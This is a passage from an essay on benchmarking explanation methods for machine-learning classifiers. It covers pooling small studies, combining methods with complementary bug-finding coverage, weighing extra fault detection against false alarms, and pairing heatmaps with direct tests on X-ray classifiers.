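Researchers can also pool small studies that share a design. Suppose five hospitals each compare methods K and L on 250 classifiers per arm. Each hospital has only about a 24% chance of detecting the five-point difference. Pooling their results gives 1,250 classifiers per arm and an 80% chance, provided that the difference is about the same everywhere. Hickey and colleagues note that some methodologists defend small trials for this reason, as long as researchers report them openly and guard against bias.

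Sokol and Vogt suggest a library of tested components, each with a record of the conditions in which it worked. For example, a proof that an algorithm calculates what it is supposed to would apply widely, while a finding about how much a display helped radiologists would apply mainly to similar users and tasks. LATEC's rankings mostly carried over between similar datasets and networks, so a team could also use earlier rankings to decide which methods to test first.

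The objection is therefore a good argument against needless variety, but not against stating the setting. Teams with similar jobs should use the same baselines and outcome measures where they can, and change one part of the setting at a time.

### Is a single winner the right goal?

Biecek and Samek argue that benchmarks shouldn't look for a single winner, because several explanations of a complex model may reveal more than the best single one. They compare this to the story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches a different part and forms a different idea of the animal.

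Suppose researchers plant 100 bugs, each in a different model. Method A finds 60. Method B finds 50, including 45 that A also finds. Method C finds 30, including only 5 that A also finds.

| Methods used | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 50 |
| C | 30 |
| A and B | 60 + 50 − 45 = 65 |
| A and C | 60 + 30 − 5 = 85 |
| B and C | at most 80 |

A team that can use only one method should choose A. If it can use two, it should add C, even though C ranks last, because C finds 25 of the bugs that A misses and B finds only 5 of them. A team that chose the top two methods, A and B, would therefore find 20 fewer bugs than one that chose A and C. Benchmarks should publish which bugs each method found, because totals don't show the overlap.

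Adding a method also adds false alarms. Suppose C raises false alarms on 30% of healthy models, none of which A flags. Among 1,000 models of which 100 are faulty, adding C would reveal 25 more faults but also flag 270 more healthy models. The team would investigate almost 11 false alarms for each extra fault. That might be worthwhile for a medical device but not for a film recommender.

The total of 85 also depends on engineers acting on every correct warning, but they may not know which explanation to believe when two disagree, or may not have time to study both. The team should therefore test the pair with its engineers as if it were a single method. A claim that A with C is better than A with B needs the same baselines and sample sizes as any other superiority claim. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs, so the team can reasonably use overlap in automatic tests to choose which pairs to put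 through a full trial.

One of the two methods can be a direct test. In the X-ray example, covering each marking on a list will expose a classifier that relies on any of them, so a heatmap that finds the same faults adds nothing. A heatmap helps if it points to a marking that nobody had listed, which the engineers can then cover to see whether the prediction changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse classifier's fault in a similar way. To measure the benefit of adding heatmaps, the hospital group should give one set of engineers only the direct test and another set both the direct test and heatmaps, with the same amount of time for each set.
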